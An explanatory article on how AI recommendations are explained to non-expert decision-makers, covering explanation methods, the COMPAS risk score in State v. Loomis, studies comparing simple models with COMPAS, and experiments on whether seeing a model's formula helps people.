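# Explaining AI recommendations to decision-makers who are not experts

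## What it means to explain a recommendation to a non-expert

An AI recommendation is an output of an AI system, such as a score, ranking, forecast or written advice, that a person should consider before making a decision. Judges see risk scores for defendants, child-welfare offices see scores for families, and patients describe their symptoms to chatbots. In these settings, a person makes the final decision but usually cannot check how the system arrived at its output. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to solve this problem. Its technical work has mostly served engineers who want to debug and improve their own models, as Jin, Fan and colleagues argue in *Invisible Users* (2023), and has given less attention to the people who must act on the outputs.

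An explanation can have two kinds of reader. The decision-maker, such as a judge, caseworker or loan officer, must choose whether to follow the recommendation. The affected person is the one the decision is about, and may want to understand, correct or contest it. Sometimes one person is both, like a patient who asks a chatbot whether a rash needs a doctor.

### Non-experts and opaque systems

Non-expert decision-makers are people who must decide on an AI recommendation without expertise in how the system works, in the subject matter, or in both. A judge knows the law and has seen many defendants, but may not know how a statistical model uses a defendant's file. A patient using a chatbot may know neither medicine nor AI. The judge can compare a score with her own knowledge of the case and notice that it looks odd, but the patient has little knowledge to check the advice against.

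A system can be opaque to one person and not to another. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know every element of it that is relevant to knowing the result. Müller then distinguishes cases by who lacks this knowledge. In "shallow" opacity, a bank could find out why its system declined a credit card but does not tell the customer. In standard black-box opacity, the bank's own analysts do not know either. In "deep" opacity, no expert could remove the opacity with any amount of effort.

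A black-box model is one whose route from input to output people cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says this can happen because the model is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. The two causes call for different remedies. If a lender keeps a two-line formula secret, publishing it solves the problem, but publishing the billions of numbers inside a large language model would hardly help a lay reader understand it. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) makes the same distinction, noting that a white box, whose insides are open to inspection, may still be opaque. Commercial systems can be both secret and complicated, and then disclosure removes only the secrecy.

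### One loan refusal, four explanations

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its actual calculation, for instance a short list of rules or a points score. Rudin holds that no single definition fits every domain, but for data in tables she often looks to sparsity, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Suppose that a lender scores applicants on two facts:

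score = 50 + 4 × (years in current job) − 10 × (missed payments)

The lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more. An applicant with 5 years in her job and 2 missed payments scores 50 + 20 − 20 = 50, so the lender refuses her.

Anyone who can multiply can redo this calculation and apply the formula to any other applicant. A reader can quickly work out that someone with no missed payments still needs two and a half years in the job to reach 60, so the lender rejects everyone who started more recently, however careful they are with money. But the formula doesn't show why one missed payment should lower the score by as much as two and a half years of work raises it, or whether the credit bureau recorded the payments correctly.

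When the model is a black box, developers usually use a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains an output after the model has produced it. The toy loan example does not need one, but it is useful for studying such explanations because we can compare them with how the output was actually produced.

One common method fits a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the original. A surrogate for the lender might be the rule "refuse anyone with two or more missed payments". This rule is easy to remember and gives the right answer for the refused applicant. It fails for an applicant with 8 years and 2 missed payments, who scores 62 and gets the loan, and for one with 1 year and no missed payments, who scores 54 and is refused. Rudin regards such errors as unavoidable, because a surrogate that matched the original everywhere would make the original superfluous. If it matches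 nine times in ten, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the reader cannot tell which. She adds that even a surrogate that matches almost perfectly may use different factors from the original. Where age and criminal history correlate with race, a surrogate that uses race could reproduce the predictions of a model that uses only age and history, and a judge who read it would wrongly conclude that the model uses race. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) still cites the risk that approximations mislead as a reason to prefer interpretable models in high-stakes fields. Whether simpler models are less accurate is a separate dispute, much of it about criminal-court risk scores.

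A feature attribution compares a case with another case, called the baseline, and divides the difference in output among the inputs. For a model that only adds up weighted inputs, each input's share is its weight times its difference from the baseline value. If the average applicant has 3 years in the job and 1 missed payment, the baseline score is 52. The refused applicant has 5 years and 2 missed payments, so she gets 4 × (5 − 3) = +8 for tenure and −10 × (2 − 1) = −10 for missed payments. These add up to −2, the difference between her score of 50 and the baseline. The attribution shows her what lowered her score and lets her check whether the lender has her facts right, but it doesn't include the pass mark, so she can't tell that she fell ten points short.

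She also cannot see how a different baseline would change the shares. If the baseline is an imaginary applicant with zero years and zero missed payments, the shares become +20 and −20. Chen, Covert and colleagues show in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) that a zero baseline can be arbitrary. In their example, being male contributes nothing to a prediction if the data code men as 0, and −10 if they code men as 1, although the two models are equivalent. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan report in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that official guidance on US credit rules suggests two ways for lenders to find the main reasons for a refusal: comparing the applicant with all applicants, or with those who only just passed. Suppose that the people who only just pass average 6 years and 1.4 missed payments. Compared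 with them, the refused applicant's tenure counts for −4 instead of +8, so it becomes a weakness rather than a strength.

Recommendations are harder to explain when inputs interact. One popular method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a team earns among its members. In its simplest version, the method starts from the baseline applicant, switches the inputs to their real values one at a time, records how far the score moves at each step, and averages over every possible order. For the original loan formula, the order makes no difference. It matters if the lender instead ignores tenure once someone has missed two payments, so that the applicant scores 30. If tenure goes first, the score rises from 52 to 60 and then falls to 30, which gives +8 for tenure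 and −30 for missed payments. If missed payments go first, the score falls from 52 to 30 and stays there, which gives −22 for missed payments and 0 for tenure. The averages are +4 for tenure and −26 for missed payments. The applicant reads that her years in the job helped her, although with two missed payments no number of years could change her score. The arithmetic is correct, but she would be wrong to read it as advice. There are also several ways to apply the Shapley value to a model. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019), Sundararajan and Najmi found that they give very different results, and that some credit inputs the model never uses.

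A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person who was refused a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have been offered it at £45,000. Under the original loan formula, the refused applicant would have reached 60 with one fewer missed payment or 2.5 more years in the job. She learns what would have needed to change and by how much, and the lender need not disclose its model.

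The weakness is the assumption that everything else stays the same. Barocas and colleagues point out that changing an input is not the same as taking an action in the world. The applicant cannot undo a missed payment, and if she moves to a better-paid job to clear her debts, her tenure drops to zero and her score to 30. The lender also decides which counterfactual she hears, and may choose one that serves its own interests. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several, but Barocas and colleagues reply that offering many will eventually reveal the model. In the toy case two are enough, because both describe points exactly on the pass mark, and anyone who knows that the formula is linear can draw a line through them to find the whole boundary between approval and refusal.

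### Faithful, convincing, justified

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. The surrogate rule about two missed payments is highly plausible, since lenders do dislike missed payments, but only partly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suspect that the worst case is a judge who receives a plausible but unfaithful explanation and believes it is the model's reasoning.

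People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to a model just by inspecting it, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg are also suspicious of models whose makers call them inherently interpretable, and treat that label as a claim to verify. For example, researchers once treated the attention weights inside language models as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on this. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that explanations that approximate a model cannot be perfectly faithful, and would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. That question seems more useful for a lay reader too, provided someone gives her the answer along with the explanation.

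Even a perfectly faithful account of how a system produced its output does not justify that output. Müller argues that a person who asks why the bank refused her wants reasons that could defend the refusal, not only its causes. A justification gives such reasons by appealing to a norm or standard. "Your score was 50 and the pass mark is 60" is a faithful account of the refusal. To justify it, the bank would have to argue that time in a job is a fair basis for lending, including to seasonal workers and parents who return to work. Barocas and colleagues describe the list of principal reasons in a US refusal letter as closer to a justification than a counterfactual is, because the applicant learns what counted against her. But the list includes no argument that those things should count.

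### Four tests

Whether an explanation works for a layperson is something that one can test, and at least four tests are worth keeping apart.

**Can the person predict what the system would output?** Researchers test this with forward simulation, in which they show people an input and the explanation, hide the model, and ask them to predict its decision. A person given the loan formula can work out that 4 years and no missed payments give a score of 66 and an approval. The figures "+8 and −10" alone don't provide enough information to do this.

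**Can the person spot the system's errors?** Some errors are in the data. If the bureau lost a payment that the applicant made, an attribution that ranks missed payments first shows her which line of her file to check. Other errors arise because the model omits a relevant fact. If the applicant missed both payments during a hospital stay, a loan officer who has the formula can see that it does not include illness and can make allowance. Rudin observes that with a black box, the decision-maker does not know how much to adjust, or even which facts the score already covers.

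The aims Wachter and colleagues list for explanations to affected people include helping them understand a decision, contest it, and learn how to get a different result in future. Contesting a decision requires different information from improving the next result. A counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different decision, may tell an applicant what to do next year but give her no argument against this year's refusal.

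**Can the person judge whether the system deserves trust?** For a decision-maker, this is a question of reliance. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, while overreliance means following wrong advice. A loan officer who always follows the score will decide correctly whenever the score is right, so judging whether the officer relies on it appropriately requires looking at cases where the system errs, not just at how often the two agree.

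An explanation can pass the fourth test without being faithful, or be faithful and still fail it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights did not reflect how the system reached its answers. Experiments are needed to find out whether real explanations improve people's decisions.

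A feeling of having understood passes none of the four tests, because each checks the person against something other than her own impression: the model's actual output, an actual mistake, a decision that she manages to change, or a track record. The feeling can also be badly wrong. People tend to overestimate how well they understand how something works, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues found something similar in *Information That Matters* (2024), an interview study with 24 people who had little or no experience of AI. Each could question a researcher for half an hour about an automated system before voting on its adoption. At the outset, only 4 of the 24 thought that they did not understand the system well, and one participant based a high rating on television programmes about AI. After the answers, self-rated understanding rose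 for 4 people and fell for 6, while confidence in the vote rose for 9.

The researchers did not measure what participants knew, so the study cannot show who was mistaken. But they cite earlier work in which people's actual understanding went up while their sense of understanding went down, probably because they had begun to notice what they were missing. The explanation would have seemed to fail if judged only by a questionnaire about how well people felt they understood. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) treats this conflict between what people report and what they can do when tested as central to the problem with post-hoc explanations.

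### What lay people ask for

Jin and colleagues interviewed 32 people without technical training about four tasks: pricing a house, checking a diabetes risk, buying a self-driving car, and studying for a biology exam with a bird-recognition tool. Participants chose among cards showing different forms of explanation, and their choices varied with the purpose. They picked the counterfactual in 18 of 22 cases when they wanted to improve their own result, but in only 7 of 38 when they were deciding how far to trust the system. For that decision, they more often picked plain figures on the system's performance (20 of 38). Attribution appeared in more than half of the selections for 8 of 11 purposes.

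Although it was popular, people tended to misread it, assuming that the listed inputs were independent of one another and that each one caused the outcome. Participants also wanted explanations mainly when the system's output differed from their own judgment, and felt less need for them when the two matched. This matters for overreliance because people would then not examine an error they shared with the system.

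People's unprompted questions go well beyond the calculation. In a study by Schmude and colleagues, participants discussed either an Austrian algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of employment or a wristband that detects falls in older people. They asked 388 questions, of which 187 concerned the system's specifications, though many of those came only after the researchers had handed out a ready-made list. The rest were about data, daily use and the setting, including what the employment agency hoped to gain, how to correct a mistake and whether there was a right of appeal. Participants who saw high risks asked above all about the intentions behind the system, which they could not have learned from any attribution or counterfactual. In *Explainability as a means for transparency?*, Werz, Borowski and Isenhardt discussed three fictitious apps in focus groups with 26 lay users and likewise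 found that background information mattered a great deal for trust. What participants demanded depended strongly on how much an error would matter.

The studies are small, with 82 participants in all, and they record what people say they want, which may differ from what would help them pass any of the four tests. Jin and colleagues recruited their participants in 2019, before the public had chatbots that would answer follow-up questions at any length.

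Several of Schmude and colleagues' participants wanted to rely on someone else's understanding instead of their own. They asked what the job centre's staff, their families, or younger people who had grown up with computers thought, and one first wanted to know whether the interviewer would have voted yes. Schmude and colleagues call this outsourcing, and regard it as an ordinary way to divide mental labour that carries a risk of over-dependence on whoever gives the answer. An expert who interprets a system or its explanations for people who cannot do so themselves is an intermediary. A layperson who relies on an intermediary has a second adviser, besides the system, whose reasoning she may be unable to check.

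## A secret risk score in a criminal court

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also believed that he had driven the car during a shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing him, the judge received a background report with risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program, and cited them when ruling out probation. Loomis asked for a new sentence, partly because the company would not disclose how the program had calculated his scores. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin denied his request but limited how judges may use such scores and ordered that written warnings accompany them.

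### What the judge and the defendant could see

Northpointe, now called Equivant, designed COMPAS to help corrections staff decide how to place, supervise and treat offenders. The program draws on a defendant's criminal file and an interview. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* puts the number of questions at 137, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of his friends take illegal drugs. Loomis's report showed three bars, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The scores are deciles, which rank a defendant against a comparison group. An 8 puts him in the eighth tenth of that group, counting from the least risky, but the judge cannot tell from it how many people with an 8 go on to reoffend.

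Loomis scored high on all three bars. The judge told him so at sentencing and gave three reasons for refusing probation: the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record under supervision), and the risk assessment. The sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in confinement.

Loomis could read the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions with his answers, including twelve earlier arrests and four new charges while on probation, so he could have pointed out any errors in them. Northpointe also explained in its published guide that the risk scores depend largely on criminal history and partly on other facts, such as substance abuse. But the company treated the weights and the calculation as a trade secret. European courts have since faced similar disputes under different law. A defence expert, David Thompson, testified that the judge did not know whether the program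 had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis argued that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it used gender only to compare men with men and women with women.

The justices knew no more about how COMPAS worked. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both lawyers about this and had received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court refused the offer over her objection.

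Loomis could therefore check his data for errors, but he could not have predicted what score different answers would produce or argued that the program gave an old arrest too much weight.

### The ruling and the warnings

Loomis relied on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but could not check whether a secret calculation was accurate. He also claimed a right to an individual sentence, whereas COMPAS predicts from data about groups. Finally, he claimed a right not to have his sex count against him.

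On accuracy, the court replied that Loomis could check his answers and dispute the resulting scores by pointing to other facts about himself. It distinguished his case from *Gardner v. Florida*, in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence had not seen in full. On individual sentencing, the justices agreed that a sentence based on the score alone would raise a constitutional problem, but thought that the score gave the judge fuller information when it was one factor among several. They held that considering gender made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

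Judges in Wisconsin may therefore consider a COMPAS score, but not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score also cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any background report that includes a score must list these limits and inform the judge that:

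- the company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- the program compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
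- its makers developed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads this list learns that the score may be wrong, but not in which direction or by how much. If nobody has tested COMPAS in Wisconsin, a score of 8 could be too high or too low for a Wisconsin defendant. The caution about minority offenders is just as hard to apply. The court cited an analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida, in which the news organisation ProPublica found that the program wrongly rated black defendants as higher-risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe disputed this finding. If a black defendant had a high score, the judge would have to decide whether to discount it without any figure for the size of the error. The caution about groups applies to every statistical forecast, including good ones.

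The five cautions do not cover what may have been the main problem in Loomis's own case. The judge later explained that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and that the scores had reinforced his view of Loomis's record. But the scores came largely from that same record, so the judge saw Loomis's arrests twice, once in the file and once as a bar chart, and treated the second as corroboration. A score can corroborate a judge's view only to the extent that it contains information he has not already counted, and without knowing how COMPAS weighted its inputs, he could not tell how much of the information was new.

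The limits on use are clearer than the cautions because a judge knows what they forbid, but it is hard to check whether judges obey them. The trial judge had named the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation, and the Supreme Court accepted his assurance that it had made no difference. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, a distinction that also depends on the judge's word. Abrahamson wanted judges to evaluate the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case. That would give an appeal court more to review, but trial judges would still have to find the information they needed for the evaluation.

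Two additions would have been more useful. The state could have collected data on how often people with each score reoffended in Wisconsin, and Northpointe could have identified which facts in the file the score already covered, without revealing its formula.

### Simpler ways to make the same prediction

Secrecy and complexity might be worth tolerating if COMPAS predicted much better than anything a judge could read. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared it with 400 people recruited online. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, giving their sex, age, current charge and previous offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and learned after each answer whether they were right.

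The average participant was correct 62.1% of the time. Pooling the answers for each of the 1,000 defendants raised accuracy to 67%, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS, according to *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), an account from the researchers' own university, Dartmouth College. The difference between the pooled answers and COMPAS was not statistically significant.

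Dressel and Farid also fitted logistic regressions, which add up weighted facts and turn the total into a probability. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* (2019) reports that a regression on the seven facts participants had seen was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. A regression on only age and the number of previous convictions was still 67% accurate, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). Abrahamson's opinion in the Wisconsin case had already cited work by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues in which gender, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests predicted as well as COMPAS.

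The comparison with lay people has held up less well than the comparison with simple models. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, with accuracy of 64% for participants, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for their own logistic regression. They then gave some participants no feedback, because judges rarely find out promptly whether they were right, and included rarer events, such as arrest for a violent crime, which happened in 11% of cases. For these violent-crime arrests, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, participants with feedback 83%, and participants without it only 60%, although the researchers had told them how rare such arrests were.

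The 89% is less impressive than it looks, because predicting that nobody would reoffend would have scored about the same. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested how well each method ranked people by risk. In one state, the half of offenders whom participants ranked as riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, little better than the 50% expected by chance. The riskiest half included 74% when ranked by the LSI-R, an established risk checklist, and 80% when ranked by the researchers' regression. Scientific American reported that researchers on the earlier study contested the new results.

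These findings are a good reason to give judges some statistical help. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* similarly argues that people naturally but wrongly expect anyone who was recently violent to be violent again, and that a valid risk estimate can correct them. The findings give little reason to use a secret formula, because an ordinary regression ranked offenders best. But they do weaken the claim that two facts are always enough. When Lin and colleagues gave their regression ten more facts about each person, its yes-or-no accuracy hardly changed, but its ranking improved. That improvement would matter to an agency with places for only the riskiest tenth of offenders.

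### A rule list that a judge could apply by hand

Statisticians consider logistic regression simple, but few judges would want to calculate one in court. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS, a method that produces a short list of if-then rules instead. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that fits.

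CORELS begins with a stock of conditions, such as "aged 18–20 and male", and looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is a penalty for length. Angelino and colleagues set it at 0.005 for the Broward County data, so an extra rule had to reduce errors by more than half a percentage point to earn its place. Trying every possible list would take far too long. The program instead calculates, for each partial list, the best value that any continuation could reach, and drops the whole branch if that cannot beat the best list found so far. When no branches remain, it has proved that no better list exists for those data and conditions. It does not prove that the list will work best on new people, so the researchers repeated the exercise ten times, each time holding back a tenth of the records for testing. A typical result was:

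1. If the defendant is 18–20 and male, predict a new offence.
2. Otherwise, if he or she is 21–22 with two or three prior offences, predict a new offence.
3. Otherwise, if there are more than three prior offences, predict a new offence.
4. Otherwise, predict no new offence.

A man of 24 with two prior offences is too old for the first two rules and has too few offences for the third, so the list predicts no new offence. At 22 he would have met the second rule, and the list would have predicted a new offence. He can see which facts to check. The judge can see that the list leaves out his job, his drug use and the present charge, and can weigh those separately without counting anything twice.

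On the records held back, the lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, and results varied by nearly two points from one test to the next. Eight other methods, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, did not differ significantly from them either. All of these methods were wrong for about one person in three. Predicting "no new offence" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time, because 46% of the people in the data reoffended. The short lists and COMPAS, with its 137 questions, improved on that by only about 12 points.

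The list still showed the racial difference ProPublica had found in COMPAS. It wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones, even though it contains no rule about race. The likely reason is visible in its rules, which depend on age and past offences. Black defendants in the Broward data were younger on average than white defendants and had longer records, with 4.4 previous crimes against 2.6. A defence lawyer could use this to argue that arrest records partly reflect where the police patrol, and a prosecutor could answer. They could not have had that argument about Loomis's bar chart. Angelino and colleagues do not recommend these particular lists to courts, and stress that the lists only predict and do not account for the different harms of wrongly jailing and wrongly releasing someone.

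### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin, one of the developers of CORELS, thinks results like these should be common. Suppose a court would accept any model whose accuracy is within one percentage point of the best. If the records are limited and the outcome is partly a matter of chance, very different formulas may meet that standard, because the data are not good enough to distinguish them. Researchers call the collection of models that meet it the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to include a model close to a simple formula, which would then be nearly as accurate as the best.

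She takes it as a sign of a large collection when quite different methods all reach similar accuracy, as they did in Broward County. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* reports 350 nearly optimal regressions generated from the same Florida records using only six yes-or-no facts. Her argument is that a simple, accurate model is likely to exist, but it does not guarantee one for any given problem, and the only way to find out is to look. CORELS helps because it finds the best list of its kind for the data. If even that list does badly in tests, the court knows how much accuracy it would lose by insisting on short rule lists.

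The existence of many good models also creates a difficulty for anyone who has to defend a particular one. In three of the ten runs, the typical CORELS list had an extra rule predicting a new offence for people aged 23–25 with two or three prior offences. When the researchers allowed only age and prior offences, the result was different again: predict a new offence for anyone with more than three prior offences, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Accuracy remained comparable to that of COMPAS. The three lists do not treat everyone alike:

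| Defendant | List typical of seven runs | List typical of three runs | Age and prior offences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 24, two prior offences | No new offence | New offence | New offence |
| Man of 19, no prior offences | New offence | New offence | No new offence |
| Woman of 40, five prior offences | New offence | New offence | New offence |

The 24-year-old could reasonably ask why the court chose a list that counts against him when another does about as well. The court could not justify its choice by accuracy alone. It would need another reason, such as that it should not label a 19-year-old a likely offender for his age and sex alone, which would favour the last list. Northpointe presumably faced the same choice when it built COMPAS, but defendants had no way of knowing what the alternatives were.

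### Where simplicity costs something

The argument is strongest for data in tables, where each column already means something to a person. A single pixel in a photograph means almost nothing, and a word's meaning depends on the words around it. For images and text, large neural networks that learn their own intermediate features are far more accurate than any formula a person could follow by hand, and no known short list of rules could replace a chatbot.

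On tabular data, the performance gap between interpretable and more complex models is often small, though it depends on what one measures. Angelino and colleagues also tried to predict which people stopped by the New York police were carrying a weapon. Logistic regression and two more complicated methods found more of the weapons than CORELS did, but also flagged more unarmed people. Which is better depends on how one weighs a missed weapon against an unnecessary search. In a larger comparison, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025), Sven Kruschel and colleagues tested seven kinds of generalised additive model against seven common machine-learning methods on twenty sets of tabular data. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In a generalised additive model, each input has its own curve that a reader can inspect. Such a model is more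 flexible than a rule list, but a reader has to go through a whole set of graphs to follow it.

In *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan raise a more fundamental objection, that simple rules can be unfair because they are simple. Such rules treat different people as if they were the same. "More than three prior offences" covers both a man whose last conviction was twenty years ago and one who was in court last month. In their mathematical model, applicants compete for something desirable and one group is at a disadvantage. They prove that for every simple rule there is a more complex one that both selects better and gives the disadvantaged group a larger share. They also prove that simplifying a rule can create a new reason to use group membership against people, because membership becomes a clue to the individual details the rule left out.

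This is a serious problem for anyone who assumes a simple model is automatically fairer. But the proof assumes that the average outcome for every combination of facts is known, and a court has only a few thousand records from which to estimate these averages. A more complex rule may therefore fit chance patterns in the data. The proof also shows only that at least one more complex rule would be fairer, which may not be the one a company sells.

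People may also find simple models harder to understand than their designers expect. Andrew Bell and colleagues tested this in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), using policy problems from education and housing. Participants did not find interpretable models clearly easier to understand than black-box models with explanations, and extra information about a model sometimes made them perform worse on tasks that measured understanding. These results are a reason to doubt that a busy judge will understand a rule list at a glance, though the list remains just as useful to a defence lawyer who has weeks to study it.

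### What happens when judges can read the score

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is a risk score for decisions about release before trial. It uses nine factors, mainly age and criminal record, and its rules are public. Angelino and colleagues call it completely transparent, although they note that officials have miscalculated it in serious cases, which led to a lawsuit. COMPAS has over 130 questions, so there are many more chances to make such mistakes, and outsiders cannot redo the calculation to catch them.

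Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran an experiment on the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly chosen cases, the judge received the score and its recommendation before deciding on bail, and in the others the judge decided without them. Their first analysis, *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (2023), found that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards. It found weak signs that the PSA led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men it rated as risky.

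*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a later analysis by Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues, examined whether the recommendations made the judge's decisions more accurate. This is hard to measure because once a judge has imposed cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done without it. The random assignment still allowed the researchers to compare the two sets of cases. They found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, and that following the algorithm alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's.

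The trial makes it hard to believe that publishing the COMPAS formula would by itself have led to better sentencing, although the evidence is limited because it comes from one county and concerns bail decisions rather than sentences. A possible explanation is that most of the nine facts were already in the file, so the judge learned little from the score, however clear it was. Publication would still matter to defendants even if it didn't change the judge's decision, because they need to see a calculation before they can challenge it.

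### Trust in an unfavourable ruling

Researchers in Dublin have measured whether an explanation makes people more willing to accept a court ruling about them. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from UCD Smurfit School, describes a study in which 859 adults in the UK imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, a second read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

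With an explanation, participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 when they were told how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when they were told how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers attribute most of the effect to participants feeling respected, because they took the explanation as a sign that the court cared whether they understood. That is a good reason for courts to explain themselves, but even with an explanation, the average participant still leaned towards appealing.

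The reported figures do not distinguish between rulings that deserved an appeal and those that did not. Discouraging an appeal against a sound ruling saves time and money, but if an explanation discourages someone whose score rests on another person's arrests, the court loses its chance to find the mistake and the higher trust does harm. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to give some participants a flawed ruling and see whether the explanation helped them notice the flaw. They would also need participants whose own cases were at stake, since it is easier to accept a ruling in an imaginary case.

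Studies of that kind are scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in the UK justice system, found no study of the effects on individuals whose cases had gone through an AI-assisted process. The evaluations it found mostly asked the staff who operate the systems how much time they had saved and how satisfied they were with the results.

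## Experiments on whether seeing the model helps

Unlike a court, researchers running an experiment can choose cases whose answers they know, include advice they know is wrong, and watch what people do with it. They can also vary how much of a model people see while keeping its advice the same.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 laypeople. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a statistical model. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions.

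### Pricing apartments with a visible or a hidden formula

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, who all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area and distance from the subway. One group had no model. The other four had a model that used either two of the facts or all eight, with its formula either visible or hidden. The two-fact formula was:

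predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

A 925-square-foot apartment with one bathroom therefore gets a prediction of $1,015,000, which appeared on screen as $1 million. With one exception, the researchers picked apartments for which both versions of the model gave the same rounded figure, so the groups received identical advice.

Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Suppose someone guesses that the model will predict $800,000, sees that it predicts $1,000,000, and then estimates $900,000. Her simulation error is the $200,000 gap between her guess and the prediction, which shows how well she can anticipate the model. Her deviation is the $100,000 gap between her final estimate and the prediction,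 which shows how closely she follows the model's advice.

On the ten ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-fact formula predicted the model's output best. People who saw the eight-fact formula did worst, even compared with those who saw no formula.

Being able to anticipate the model did not make people follow it more closely. On average, their estimates differed from the model's by about the same amount whether they saw the two-fact formula or had the eight-fact model with its formula hidden. The group with the simple formula reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the model on a five-point scale, but this difference disappeared in the next experiment. Participants who had a model priced ordinary apartments better than those who had none, but worse than the model alone, so on average they would have done better by following it more closely.

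The last two apartments tested whether people would notice when the model was badly wrong. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. For an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, it gives $1,516,000, which is far too much. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated figure than people who could not. The other apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and had sold for $649,000, although the two-fact formula gave $1,190,000. For this apartment, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they deviated from the model, but those who saw a formula made larger errors about the price. People who had no model made smaller errors than either group.

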